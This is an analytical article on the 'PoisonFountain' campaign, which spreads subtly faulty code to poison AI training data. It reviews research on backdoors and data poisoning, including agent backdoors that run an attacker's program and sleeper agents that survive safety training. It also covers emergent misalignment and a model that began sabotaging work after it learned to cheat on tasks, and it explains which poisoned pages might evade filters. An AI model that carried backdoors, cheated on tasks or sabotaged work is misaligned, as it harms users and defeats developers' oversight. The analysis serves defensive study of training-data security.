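Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned pages into the training data, not producing enough poison. An attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could simply make that page longer. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the data themselves, which PoisonFountain's helpers can't do.

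### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

Souly and colleagues measured their main backdoor during pretraining. The public uses models that have also gone through post-training, so an attack that disappears at that stage would harm hardly anyone.

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), had found that a backdoor that made models produce gibberish could survive post-training even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens carried it. But according to Souly and colleagues, backdoors that made the same models comply with harmful requests mostly did not survive. Also in 2024, Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic showed that backdoors planted by fine-tuning, rather than during pretraining, can persist through safety training, especially in larger models.

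*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also describes an attack without a trigger, which is closer to what PoisonFountain attempts. The poison promoted one product or factual answer over a rival, and the finished models then leaned towards that choice for all users. But it pushed the models in the same direction each time, while PoisonFountain's errors are all different.

Two other experiments were more encouraging for developers. Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar treatment cut it almost to zero in Pythia. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer unaware of the backdoor couldn't target it so precisely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant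 a backdoor among the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean human preferences for harmless answers deactivated the backdoor in models of up to 8 billion parameters. This clean training also covered the kind of request that the backdoor affected.

The best evidence that a backdoor can last comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), in which Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then put them through three stages of clean post-training. The finished models were agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Their hidden behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in an ordinary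 request.

When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing the file-path trigger and 10.5% of those containing the rare string. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Poisoning again did not reduce general ability, as the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after poisoned pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model.

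But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or around half a million documents of the length used. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times the 250 used in the 2025 study, the success rate with the rare string fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, in single runs of the largest model. The two studies differ in several ways, so the drop doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that 250 is a poor guide to how many documents an attacker needs to plant a harmful action that survives post-training.

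How the documents presented the behaviour also mattered. Those that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as in a note about a routine repair, produced the 92.7%, while those that imitated conversations in which an assistant issued the command reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model absorbs the prose as a fact about the world, which later training never corrects. PoisonFountain's pages contain no consistent rule of this kind.

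Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command. They leave open whether an attacker could teach a model just as durably to insert subtle flaws suited to whatever program it is writing. Subtle flaws are much closer to PoisonFountain's aim, though the campaign wants them to appear without a trigger.

### When the attacker controls the training

In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear demonstrated data poisoning on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes Paxton-Fear as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at the software company Semgrep. The attack took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a summary of press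 reports, adds that ten malicious examples were enough to get the model to run an attacker's code.

Ten is far fewer than 250, but Paxton-Fear was fine-tuning the model directly. Someone doing this chooses the model and all the examples, decides how often to repeat them, and can check the result and try again. A crawler doesn't have to collect the examples, they don't have to pass a developer's filters, and no further training follows unless the attacker wants it. A website owner who relays PoisonFountain's pages controls none of this.

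The danger in Paxton-Fear's case falls on people who download an altered model from a stranger. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a similar warning about models edited to stop refusing requests, which are popular and which users seldom inspect. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, extend the concern to companies that build coding agents from other people's models or post-training datasets. PoisonFountain instead targets companies that build their own models and choose the training data, so neither the hour nor the $100 indicates how likely it is to succeed.

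## Experiments that train models on faulty code

PoisonFountain's pages contain bad code but no backdoor trigger, so experiments that train models on bad code resemble the campaign more closely than backdoor studies do. No published study appears to have trained a model on the campaign's own pages. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the pages but did not train a model on them, and their evidence about damage to models comes only from attacks that other researchers had published. Any estimate of the pages' effect on a model therefore has to rely on experiments with other flawed data.

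Training on faulty code could make a model write more of the same kinds of bugs, get worse at programming in general, or behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. There is good evidence that models copy bugs, but the evidence on general programming ability is mixed. Bad behaviour outside coding is well documented, though mainly after concentrated fine-tuning.

### Copying bugs

In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), Improta, Tufano and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. They checked the functions with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns without running it. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of them as low quality, and another 0.84% had syntax errors. They then removed the flawed functions, fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest, and asked both versions to write the same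 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first version's output and 2.16% of the second's.

Removing about 6% of the training data therefore cut the number of flagged functions by nearly two thirds. But few of the flaws resemble PoisonFountain's. More than half of the issues in the training data were breaches of good practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding, and only about 6% concerned correctness. The published percentages imply that correctness issues in the output fell by a third, from about 1,875 to 1,283, while issues of all kinds fell by 69%. Semgrep would probably miss a wrong sign in an orbit calculation. It was also used both to clean the training data and to check the output, so the second version's training data lacked exactly the patterns that the test counted.

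Before any fine-tuning, Semgrep found flaws in 7.09% of the model's functions. The share was lower after fine-tuning, even on the uncleaned data, which was 5% flawed.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied existing models to investigate what happens to bugs in pretraining data, a question fine-tuning can't answer. They took 16,899 single-statement mistakes that Java programmers had made and later corrected, then checked which versions occur in The Stack v2, a public collection used to train StarCoder2 and other open models. In 1,109 cases only the buggy version appeared, and in 2,335 only the corrected one.

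The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the buggy and corrected versions. By one common measure, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 favoured the correction in 62% of cases where its training data contained only the correction, 57% where the data contained neither version and 44% where it contained only the bug. The choice of measure matters a good deal, because comparing the least probable token in each version instead raises the last figure from 44% to 78%.

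When the models had to write the missing line themselves, their output matched the buggy version far more often than the corrected one, especially where the training data contained only the buggy version. The StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters behaved similarly, so size alone gave little protection.

The kind of mistake also mattered. Models consistently favoured the correction when the bug was a wrong operator, whichever version was in their data, but wrong numbers in the data affected them much more. Mellum-4B, another code model, favoured the corrected number by 87 cases to 31 when its data contained only the correction, but the wrong number by 102 to 56 when it contained only the bug. If the pattern holds for PoisonFountain, a model would be more likely to learn the satellite program's altered Earth radius, a silent error, than its wrong sign.

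However, this was not a controlled experiment. The bugs that appeared in the data without their fixes had survived for an average of 14,152 commits (saved sets of changes), compared with 6,169 for the whole collection. They may be mistakes that are easy to make and hard to notice, which a model might produce even without training on them. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviews 114 papers on flawed training data and flawed generated code and finds 12 recurring links between the two, but it lists controlled attribution (showing that a particular flaw in the data caused a particular flaw in the output) as an open research need.

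### General programming ability

A model can copy bad habits from its training data without solving fewer problems. Improta and colleagues also tested their models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests. The model trained on flawed data solved 51% and the one trained on cleaned data solved 50%, a difference well within chance. Before this training, the model solved 39%.

Researchers have done much more damage when they designed the changes to harm models. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to help code owners stop others from fine-tuning models on their code without permission. They fine-tuned the same size of DeepSeek-Coder on 100,000 Java functions. The model solved 31% of a set of Java problems before fine-tuning, 38% after fine-tuning on clean code, and 20% after fine-tuning on data in which the researchers had altered 10% of the functions.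 A larger model, CodeLlama-7B, scored 31% after fine-tuning on the clean code and 23% after fine-tuning on the poisoned version.

The altered programs all still worked correctly, so the model got worse even though no bugs had been added to its training data. Xiao and colleagues also tested an older method, CoProtector, which damages the code or its comments more crudely. Reversing the meaning of comments had no significant effect, even when it was done to every function. Corrupting the code, splicing in pieces of other programs, or obscuring the names in it noticeably harmed the model only when all the training data was damaged.

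PoisonFountain is more like the cruder methods, because the content of its pages is wrong. But the resemblance is loose, since almost all of the campaign's code is syntactically valid, while CoProtector's corrupted code usually won't compile. Xiao and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in pretraining from scratch.

Other experiments found that wrong programs can be useful training material. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, had the model DeepSeek-R1 write solutions to programming-contest problems, with its reasoning, and ran the solutions against tests. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different selections:

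| Training solutions | Number | Score on LiveCodeBench | Score on CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failed all the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

With equal numbers of examples, the model learned at least as much from the failed solutions as from the successful ones. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions came from harder problems, which likely explains the result. An attempt at a hard problem can contain a lot of sound reasoning and useful code even if the final program is wrong. The result therefore shows that other qualities of an example can outweigh its errors, not that errors are good for a model. The same could be true of a long PoisonFountain program with a few altered lines, though the campaign's pages lack the reasoning that may have helped in this experiment.

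Experiments differ on how much models gain when wrong answers are removed from their training data. A survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), reports that the OpenThoughts3 project tested various ways of filtering answers and found none significantly better than training on all of them. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that removing failed solutions increased the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt on three programming tests. The chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed rose clearly on only one of the three and otherwise changed little. This suggests that the failed solutions mostly made correct answers less frequent without destroying the model's ability to find them. The comparison did not hold the amount of training fixed, so it can't isolate the effect of the failed solutions.

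There is also a reassuring result for pretraining, but it concerns gibberish rather than faulty code. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 8 billion tokens of web text, adding random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The training loss on clean text, which measures how badly a model predicts that text, rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. On four text classification tests, a simple classifier built on the model trained without noise averaged 71.2%, and one built on the model trained with 20% noise averaged 71.3%.

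Their mathematical explanation assumes that random noise and ordinary text have no contexts in common. A model can then learn to predict nonsense after nonsense without changing its predictions after normal sentences. PoisonFountain's pages don't satisfy that assumption, because they look like ordinary programs up to the first error. A model's tolerance of 20% gibberish is therefore weak evidence of how 20% faulty code would affect it.

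### Bad behaviour outside coding

In early 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned several models on examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. They used 6,000 such examples for OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then produced insecure code and also responded to general prompts in toxic and problematic ways. The effects were strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

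The control experiments are the most informative for PoisonFountain. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material did not produce it either. That code was just as unsafe, but the assistant was not deceiving anyone. The harm therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant as well as on the quality of the code.

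A poisoned page is much weaker evidence of bad intent, because it doesn't show an assistant responding to a user, and an error such as a wrong planetary radius looks like an accident. A model might still learn to associate these pages with sabotage, particularly if people discuss the campaign online in detail, but none of these experiments tested that.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others produced the same kind of general misbehaviour without faulty code, by fine-tuning models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the effect. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during post-training also began to sabotage other work. Training repeatedly rewarded the cheating because it earned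 high scores. A faulty page from a crawl would not be rewarded in this way.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the misbehaviour to narrow fine-tuning that erodes a model's existing safety training. If that is right, PoisonFountain's pages would be less likely to cause it, because they would enter during pretraining, before there was any safety training to erode.

### From fine-tuning to a web crawl

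Most of these experiments used fine-tuning because it takes much less computing power than pretraining. Improta and colleagues needed about 48 hours on three ordinary graphics cards for each model, while pretraining a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. But fine-tuning on bad examples unusually favours an attacker, because the researchers choose a narrow dataset and feed it to a finished model. If every example is insecure, every adjustment pushes the model in roughly the same direction, and no later training counteracts this.

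A web crawl contains correct programs alongside faulty ones for the same tasks, and training on the correct ones steers the model towards the right answer. Post-training then rewards code that passes tests. Fine-tuning experiments therefore probably overstate the effect the same pages would have in a crawl. The effect in a crawl could still be larger, because a model trains on far more text in pretraining and some of what it learns there can survive later correction, as Hu and colleagues' backdoors did.

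The amount of poison matters even in deliberate attacks. *PoisonBench* tested 22 models trained on preference data that an attacker had tampered with. It found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share of the data and the attack's effect, meaning that the results form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. Souly and colleagues found an exception, in which the attack's success did not depend on the poisoned share, but their 250 poisoned documents all taught one response to a unique trigger.

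About 5% of the functions in Improta and colleagues' data were flawed. To make up the same share of a collection that already held 20 trillion tokens, the campaign would need to add roughly a trillion tokens. It would serve that much in about four days at its target of a terabyte a day, though serving pages is much easier than getting them into training data.

### How the dose matters

Even the share of wrong examples in the whole collection is only a rough guide to their effect. As with the plus and minus signs, the effect depends on the share of wrong examples among those that deal with the same point. If that share is p, a model that matches its data assigns the wrong version a probability of p.

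What the user sees depends on how the software chooses from those probabilities. If it samples, picking at random in proportion to them, the wrong version appears about p of the time. If it always takes the likeliest answer, the right version wins as long as p is below one half. Many products use a setting between these two, called the temperature (T), which changes the chance of the wrong version to

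p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

At T = 1, the wrong version appears with probability p. If p is 10%, lowering T to 0.5 reduces that to 1.2%. However, small chances add up in long programs. If p is 1% at each of 20 independent points in a program, 18% of programs sampled at T = 1 will have at least one point wrong.

Now suppose that 50 poisoned pages get the same point wrong:

| Correct examples | p | Wrong when sampling | Likeliest answer if all 50 make the same error | Likeliest answer if all 50 errors differ |
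|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 | correct | correct |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 1 in 21 | correct | correct |
| 20 | 71% | 5 in 7 | wrong | correct |

The last column is more relevant to PoisonFountain because each defect that Zhang and colleagues confirmed appeared only once in their sample. With 20 correct examples and 50 different errors, the correct version has a probability of 29% and each wrong one only 1.4%. Sampling from these probabilities would still usually produce an error, but software that chose the most likely version would get it right. This protection is weaker for wrong signs than for wrong numbers, because a plus sign has fewer plausible replacements and the errors are therefore more likely to match.

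The example assumes that the model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly, that it can't distinguish poisoned pages from good ones by their context, and that no later training rewards correct code. It also assumes that all 50 pages get through the developer's filters.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how closely models match the frequencies in their training data by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. A model that matched its data would give half the probability to the correct answer and half to all the wrong answers combined. When the errors were random, smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer, but its share reached 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct answer's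 share in the same model was 48.8%, which Krestnikov attributes to the wrong answers being slightly shorter.

Random errors may therefore do a little less damage than the example predicts, but a regular pattern in the errors can remove that advantage. Krestnikov compared random errors with errors that a model could learn to predict from the problem, using models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters. The correct answer's share was 55% with random errors and 43% with predictable ones. PoisonFountain's errors look mostly random, which would favour the models unless the software that generates the errors follows patterns a model could learn. Krestnikov's models were small and trained on simple mathematics, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a leading model.

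The assumption about context is also too simple. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, found that Codex wrote more bugs when its prompt contained subtly buggy code. The relevant value of p is therefore the share of wrong examples among code that resembles the user's own, so a careless programmer may see more of the campaign's errors than a careful one.

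Rare topics are more vulnerable to poisoning because the training data has fewer correct examples to offset the bad ones, as in the bottom row of the table. Models are also weaker on rare topics even without poisoning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that a pretrained model will make mistakes even if its training data has no errors. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as people's birthdays, the expected error rate is at least the fraction of facts that appear only once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

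Function names in an obscure programming library are often just as arbitrary. A few poisoned pages about such a library could cause a model to mislead the library's few users while hardly affecting the model's score on a general programming test. Those users would also struggle to tell whether an invented function name came from a poisoned page, since models already make up names when they have too few examples to learn from.

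## How training data is filtered and whether filters would catch the pages

The leading AI companies disclose little about how they choose training data. The best public evidence comes from developers who release their models or datasets and describe how they made them. Companies that don't disclose their process could do more checking than these developers do, or less.

Developers usually clean code from repositories separately from code on ordinary web pages. *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance, 2025) describes both processes for a family of programming models. ByteDance's engineers removed duplicates and files with syntax errors from GitHub data, which cut the raw volume by about 98%. They then had a large language model rate 222,066 files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. They trained a much smaller model to imitate these ratings and used it to discard roughly the lowest-scoring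 tenth of the files.

The engineers first had to find the code on the web. Some pages mark code with HTML tags, and for the rest they trained a fast text classifier. It found 99% of the code-related pages in a test set, but only 45% of the pages it picked were code-related. This process selected about 3% of Common Crawl, and a language model then scored the pages. Documentation sites scored high because of their tidy formatting, while forums scored low despite useful content, so the engineers set different thresholds for different kinds of site. Much of PoisonFountain's prose imitates documentation, which this kind of scoring rates highly.

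In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used only files from GitHub. They grouped near-duplicates, kept about half the files in each group, and then selected files that contain algorithms. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) started with Python files from The Stack v2. They discarded files that would not compile, then those that scored below 7 out of 10 on Pylint, a program that checks style and looks for common mistakes.

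| Developer | Step | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Duplicates and syntax errors, GitHub | about 98% |
| ByteDance | Low quality scores, GitHub | about 10% of the rest |
| ByteDance | Pages unrelated to code, Common Crawl | about 97% |
| Tu and colleagues | Near-duplicates | about 40% |
| Tu and colleagues | Selection for algorithms, 11 languages | about 88% |
| Fujii and colleagues | Syntax errors | 9.7% |
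| Fujii and colleagues | Low Pylint scores | 34.3% of the rest |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because The Stack v2 had already been partly cleaned. But few of these steps check whether a program gives the right answer. The word "quality" can also mislead, since *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining. In Tu and colleagues' data, 92.26% of the Python files already met the quality threshold. A model trained on files chosen by quality alone averaged 24.0% on four Python tests, compared with 25.2% for one trained on unselected files and 37.1% for one trained on files chosen for their algorithms.

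### Why web code gets different treatment

The campaign's pages reach developers mainly through the web, and web code is a large source of training data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists code from Common Crawl pages among its sources. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) used 428 billion tokens of web code three times, which made web code the largest code source in the first training phase.

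That web code came from a collection by the chip company NVIDIA. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes how engineers used a language model to strip menus and other clutter from the pages, with strict instructions to keep the code. For Python from repositories, they had a language model rewrite all of the code, then checked the results for syntax errors and with Pylint. A poisoned program on a gardening website would therefore go through the process designed to preserve code exactly, while the same program on GitHub would be rewritten.

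Source files and web pages are filtered separately partly because rules for source files, such as a maximum line length of 1,000 characters, don't suit web pages, as *Every Sample Matters* (2025) explains. *MidTool* (2026) also uses separate processes, with keyword and address checks for web pages. The extraction tool matters too. In *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), adding web code to the training data lowered a model's score on a programming test when one tool had extracted the code, while two other tools gave better results.

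*Every Sample Matters* also supports what Ifkaluva said on Hacker News about trial models. The developers it describes accept a new dataset only if a model trained with it beats a comparison model on programming tests. This check would exclude a dataset full of poison, but a few thousand bad pages in an otherwise useful web crawl would probably change the scores too little for anyone to notice.

Developers were still training on NVIDIA's collection in mid-2026, but it predates PoisonFountain and so can't contain the campaign's pages. Tu and colleagues stopped downloading repositories in October 2025, also before the campaign began. Developers can avoid the pages by reusing old collections until they need newer data.

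### The orbit program, step by step

If the satellite program had only its wrong sign or only its wrong radius, the usual steps would probably have these results:

| Step | Wrong sign | Wrong radius |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate removal | usually passes | usually passes |
| Syntax check | passes | passes |
| Pylint | passes | passes |
| Quality score | probably passes | probably passes |
| Rewriting by a language model | possibly corrected | possibly corrected |
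| Running the calculation | crashes | passes |
| Comparing the result with a known answer | caught | caught |

Pylint checks for problems such as undefined names and unused variables, and neither error is of that kind. Fujii and colleagues also penalised files with too many comments, by multiplying the Pylint score by 1 − c, where c is the share of a file's tokens that are comments. A file with a perfect score of 10 would fail only if c were above 30%. In the fragment posted on Hacker News, comments make up only about 14% of the tokens, because its long explanation is in a text string, which doesn't count as a comment. The penalty would therefore lower a perfect score only to about 8.6.

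The program would also do well on most of ByteDance's quality criteria because it has clear names and a documented function. The absence of logical errors is one of more than a dozen items in the instructions. ByteDance gives an example of a neat, well-commented program that is supposed to describe the temperature but tests whether a number is both below 0 and above 1, a condition no number can meet. ByteDance uses the example to argue that hand-written rules and human judgement are unreliable, but the example doesn't show that the company's small scoring model would catch such a mistake.

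Rewriting the code has a better chance of removing errors than filtering it. Fujii and colleagues had Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, rewrite each Python file twice, first to improve its style and then to make it complete and efficient. For the second rewrite, they told the model to produce code that is "free of errors and runs correctly". The two rewrites raised a model's score on a programming test by about 14 points, while the syntax and style filters raised it by only one or two. But Fujii and colleagues did not measure how often rewriting corrected a wrong constant, and any error it missed would remain in the tidier code.

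Some developers run code when cleaning their training data. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes "selective execution checks" that remove programs that fail to run. However, the fragment only defines the function for the orbit calculation and never calls it, so running the fragment would not expose the error. The wrong sign causes a crash only when other code calls the function with an altitude.

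If the wrong radius is the only error, the function runs normally, and the mistake can be found only by comparing its output with a correct answer from another source. The worked example in the program's explanation can't be used for this, because it gives 67.4° when the correct figure is 67.0°. A test based on that example with a tolerance of 0.1° would reject the correct program as well.

SpicyLemonZest posted the sample in atomic128's thread as a challenge to find the major errors at a glance without looking anything up. A careful reader can find the wrong sign that way, because the explanation contradicts the code. The explanation and the code also give different values for the Earth's radius. A language model asked specifically to check the program should detect these contradictions, and could very likely supply the true radius as well. An altered constant for an obscure electronic component,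 with no explanation to contradict it, would be far harder to spot.

### How well language models find bugs

Tests suggest that language models catch many bugs but also flag a lot of correct code as faulty. The balance between catches and false alarms depends heavily on the instructions the models are given.

Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, came closest to testing planted errors under controlled conditions. A backtest is a trial of a trading strategy on past data. They wrote 48 sound backtests and made a flawed version of each by changing one detail of the method, for example letting the program use future prices. Then they asked the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to review the code:

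| Instructions | Flawed programs caught | Sound programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 73% | 94% |
| With a list of eight possible flaws | 100% | 21% |
| With the list and a warning that sound programs are common | 100% | 0% |

With the last set of instructions, the older GPT-4o mini also caught every flawed program, but it wrongly flagged 79% of the sound ones. The test was small and artificial, and the best results depended on a list of possible flaws. A developer could write a similar list for PoisonFountain after studying its pages, though "any wrong number" is much broader than a known mistake in finance.

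Models can also err by letting bugs through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested ways of checking 200 warnings from a bug-finding program, 40 about confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. When OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, made the final decision, it correctly dismissed 124 false alarms but also dismissed 18 real bugs. When the same model only built a test set-up for each warning and a conventional program analyser made the decision, 102 false alarms and no real bugs were dismissed. Analysing how the code behaves was therefore safer than relying on the model's decision, but it takes more work for each program.

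*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models often rejected correct programs, especially when given more elaborate instructions. Claude 4.5 usually accepted no more than 6–7% of the buggy programs, but it rejected a moderate to high share of correct ones. The models had a written description of what each program should do. A page from a web crawl often has none, so a reviewer must also guess what the code is meant to do.

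Models have even more trouble finding bugs in whole software projects. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had ten recent models search 20 projects for 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. The best result was 20.8% of those bugs. The rate for PoisonFountain's errors could be different, because the models tended to find different bugs from the maintainers. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the models' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes, so models seem inclined to look for the sort of mistake in the orbit program.

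*PROBE* also shows a problem with any filter that rejects faulty code. Depending on the model and its settings, the searches produced between 2,027 and 8,372 bug reports in 4,468 files from actively maintained projects, and about 85% of the reports checked were valid. A developer who discarded every file in which a model could find a real bug would also lose a large amount of honest, useful code.

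Statistical detectors have a different weakness: they can miss errors that look like ordinary code. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) describes a detector that learns from a few clean programs which short sequences of tokens are normal, then flags tokens that make a program less predictable. This suits a backdoor with an unusual trigger. In the orbit program, the detector would be more likely to flag the odd phrase "half+angle", a harmless slip in a comment, than the minus sign that breaks the calculation, because a minus sign between two variables is ordinary.

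In atomic128's thread, mapontosevenths was confident that such statistics, together with readability scores, would catch the pages as easily as they catch old-fashioned web spam. That is plausible for randomly generated nonsense, but much less so for programs that are almost entirely genuine.

### What it would cost to check a whole crawl

Fujii and colleagues recorded the computing time the 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed to score 20.8 million Python files, which averaged 836 tokens each. The job took 19,477 chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100s, or about 1.1 chip-hours for every million tokens. At that rate, scoring NVIDIA's 428 billion tokens of web code would take about 480,000 chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2, that would cost roughly $1 million, and scoring a general collection of 20 trillion tokens would cost about $45 million.

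These figures are for a score based mainly on style. *PROBE* gives an idea of what a search for bugs would cost. One search of all 20 of its projects, which contain about 1.14 million lines of code, cost between $8 and $1,185. The cheapest search found 5.3% of the maintainers' bugs, and the most expensive found 20.8%. Assuming ten tokens to a line, the same searches of NVIDIA's web code would cost between $300,000 and $45 million.

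A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford this, but it wouldn't need to use its most expensive model on every page. ByteDance's small scoring model exists to avoid that expense, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar saving. A small model could scan every page and pass only the suspicious ones to a better model. But a small model can learn to match a large model's judgments about formatting more easily than its knowledge of facts such as planetary radii.

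False alarms matter as well as computing costs. If a share π of pages is poisoned, and a detector catches a share d of those but also flags a share f of good pages, then the proportion of flagged pages that are really poisoned is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In Ulesov and colleagues' best result, the detector raised no false alarms on 48 sound programs, which is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 7.4%. Suppose that one page in 1,000 is poisoned and the detector catches them all. At that rate, only one flagged page in 75 would be poisoned. So many false alarms would be intolerable for a person reviewing code, but a developer cleaning training data might accept losing 7.4% of the good pages. For comparison, Fujii and colleagues discarded over a third of their programs for poor style.

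### The case that public poison defeats itself

Critics of PoisonFountain point out that anyone can download its output, including the companies it targets. In speckx's *AI Resistance* (2026), a Hacker News discussion from April, the user vidarh argued that developers can use the same poisoning method to make examples, train a detector on them, and exclude whatever it flags. They could also train models to resist the poison.

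A developer could fairly easily train a classifier to detect PoisonFountain's pages by requesting 100,000 of them from the campaign's server and mixing them with genuine programs. The classifier could learn patterns left by the software that makes the pages, such as symbols swapped inside comments, without understanding subjects like orbital geometry. If a page is an altered copy of a public file, the developer could also look for the original and compare the two.

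vidarh called this an instance of the halting problem, a famous proof that no program can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Several users rejected the comparison. lxgr's objection was that some patterns can't be learned from examples. A model can't learn, for instance, to recognise which hash belongs to which text. vidarh accepted that the argument doesn't hold in every case, but replied that poison must differ noticeably from good data to have any effect. That reply is too quick, because the difference may be a fact about the world rather than anything visible on the page. Still, the practical argument doesn't depend on the halting problem, only on whether this particular software leaves recognisable traces.

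The campaign's best defense against filtering is that its output keeps changing, so a classifier trained on one version of the generator might miss the next. But developers filter a crawl after collecting it, often months later, so they can save samples of each version as it appears and then search the whole collection with a detector trained on all of them. The campaign's pages therefore have to escape detectors that don't exist yet, and the campaign can't withdraw a page once a crawler has copied it.

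Another reply is that filters also discard good data by mistake. In atomic128's thread, functionmouse said that a rat that rejected every poison without error would starve. vidarh answered that a detector can be imprecise as long as it doesn't exclude too much, and the large shares of data that developers already discard support this. The exception is a subject with only a few good pages, where losing them could do more harm than the poison.

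In speckx's thread, kibwen argued that developers may not bother to protect obscure subjects. Poisoners could openly target a topic like speedrunning the video game *Dark Souls* and still succeed, because no company would earn enough from accurate answers to pay for the cleaning. vidarh replied that if nobody cares about a topic, poisoning it doesn't matter. kibwen disagreed, since a small community could use poison to keep its knowledge from anyone who only asks a chatbot. That would be a real effect, but very different from damaging machine intelligence in general. PoisonFountain also spreads its errors over many subjects, so a general detector would protect obscure ones at no extra cost.

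The user lepus compared poisoned training data to email spam, where filters worked well as long as companies had reason to invest in them. AI developers have both the money and the motive to invest, so the comparison suggests their filters should work well for now.

ByteDance and NVIDIA published their methods before the campaign began, so neither describes a defence against it. The confident claims in these threads that large companies already have such a defence come from forum users.

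### Correcting errors after pretraining

Even if some poisoned pages pass every filter, post-training on automatically tested code could correct what a model learned from them. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the solutions that pass the tests more likely, so an occasional error such as a wrong sign would become rarer.

Published methods show why poisoned pages have little chance of getting into this stage. For its reasoning model, ByteDance used contest problems and excluded any whose answers it couldn't check. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes building tasks from changes that real GitHub projects had accepted and that came with relevant tests. Someone who uploaded poisoned projects to GitHub would have to imitate that history of changes and tests as well as the code.

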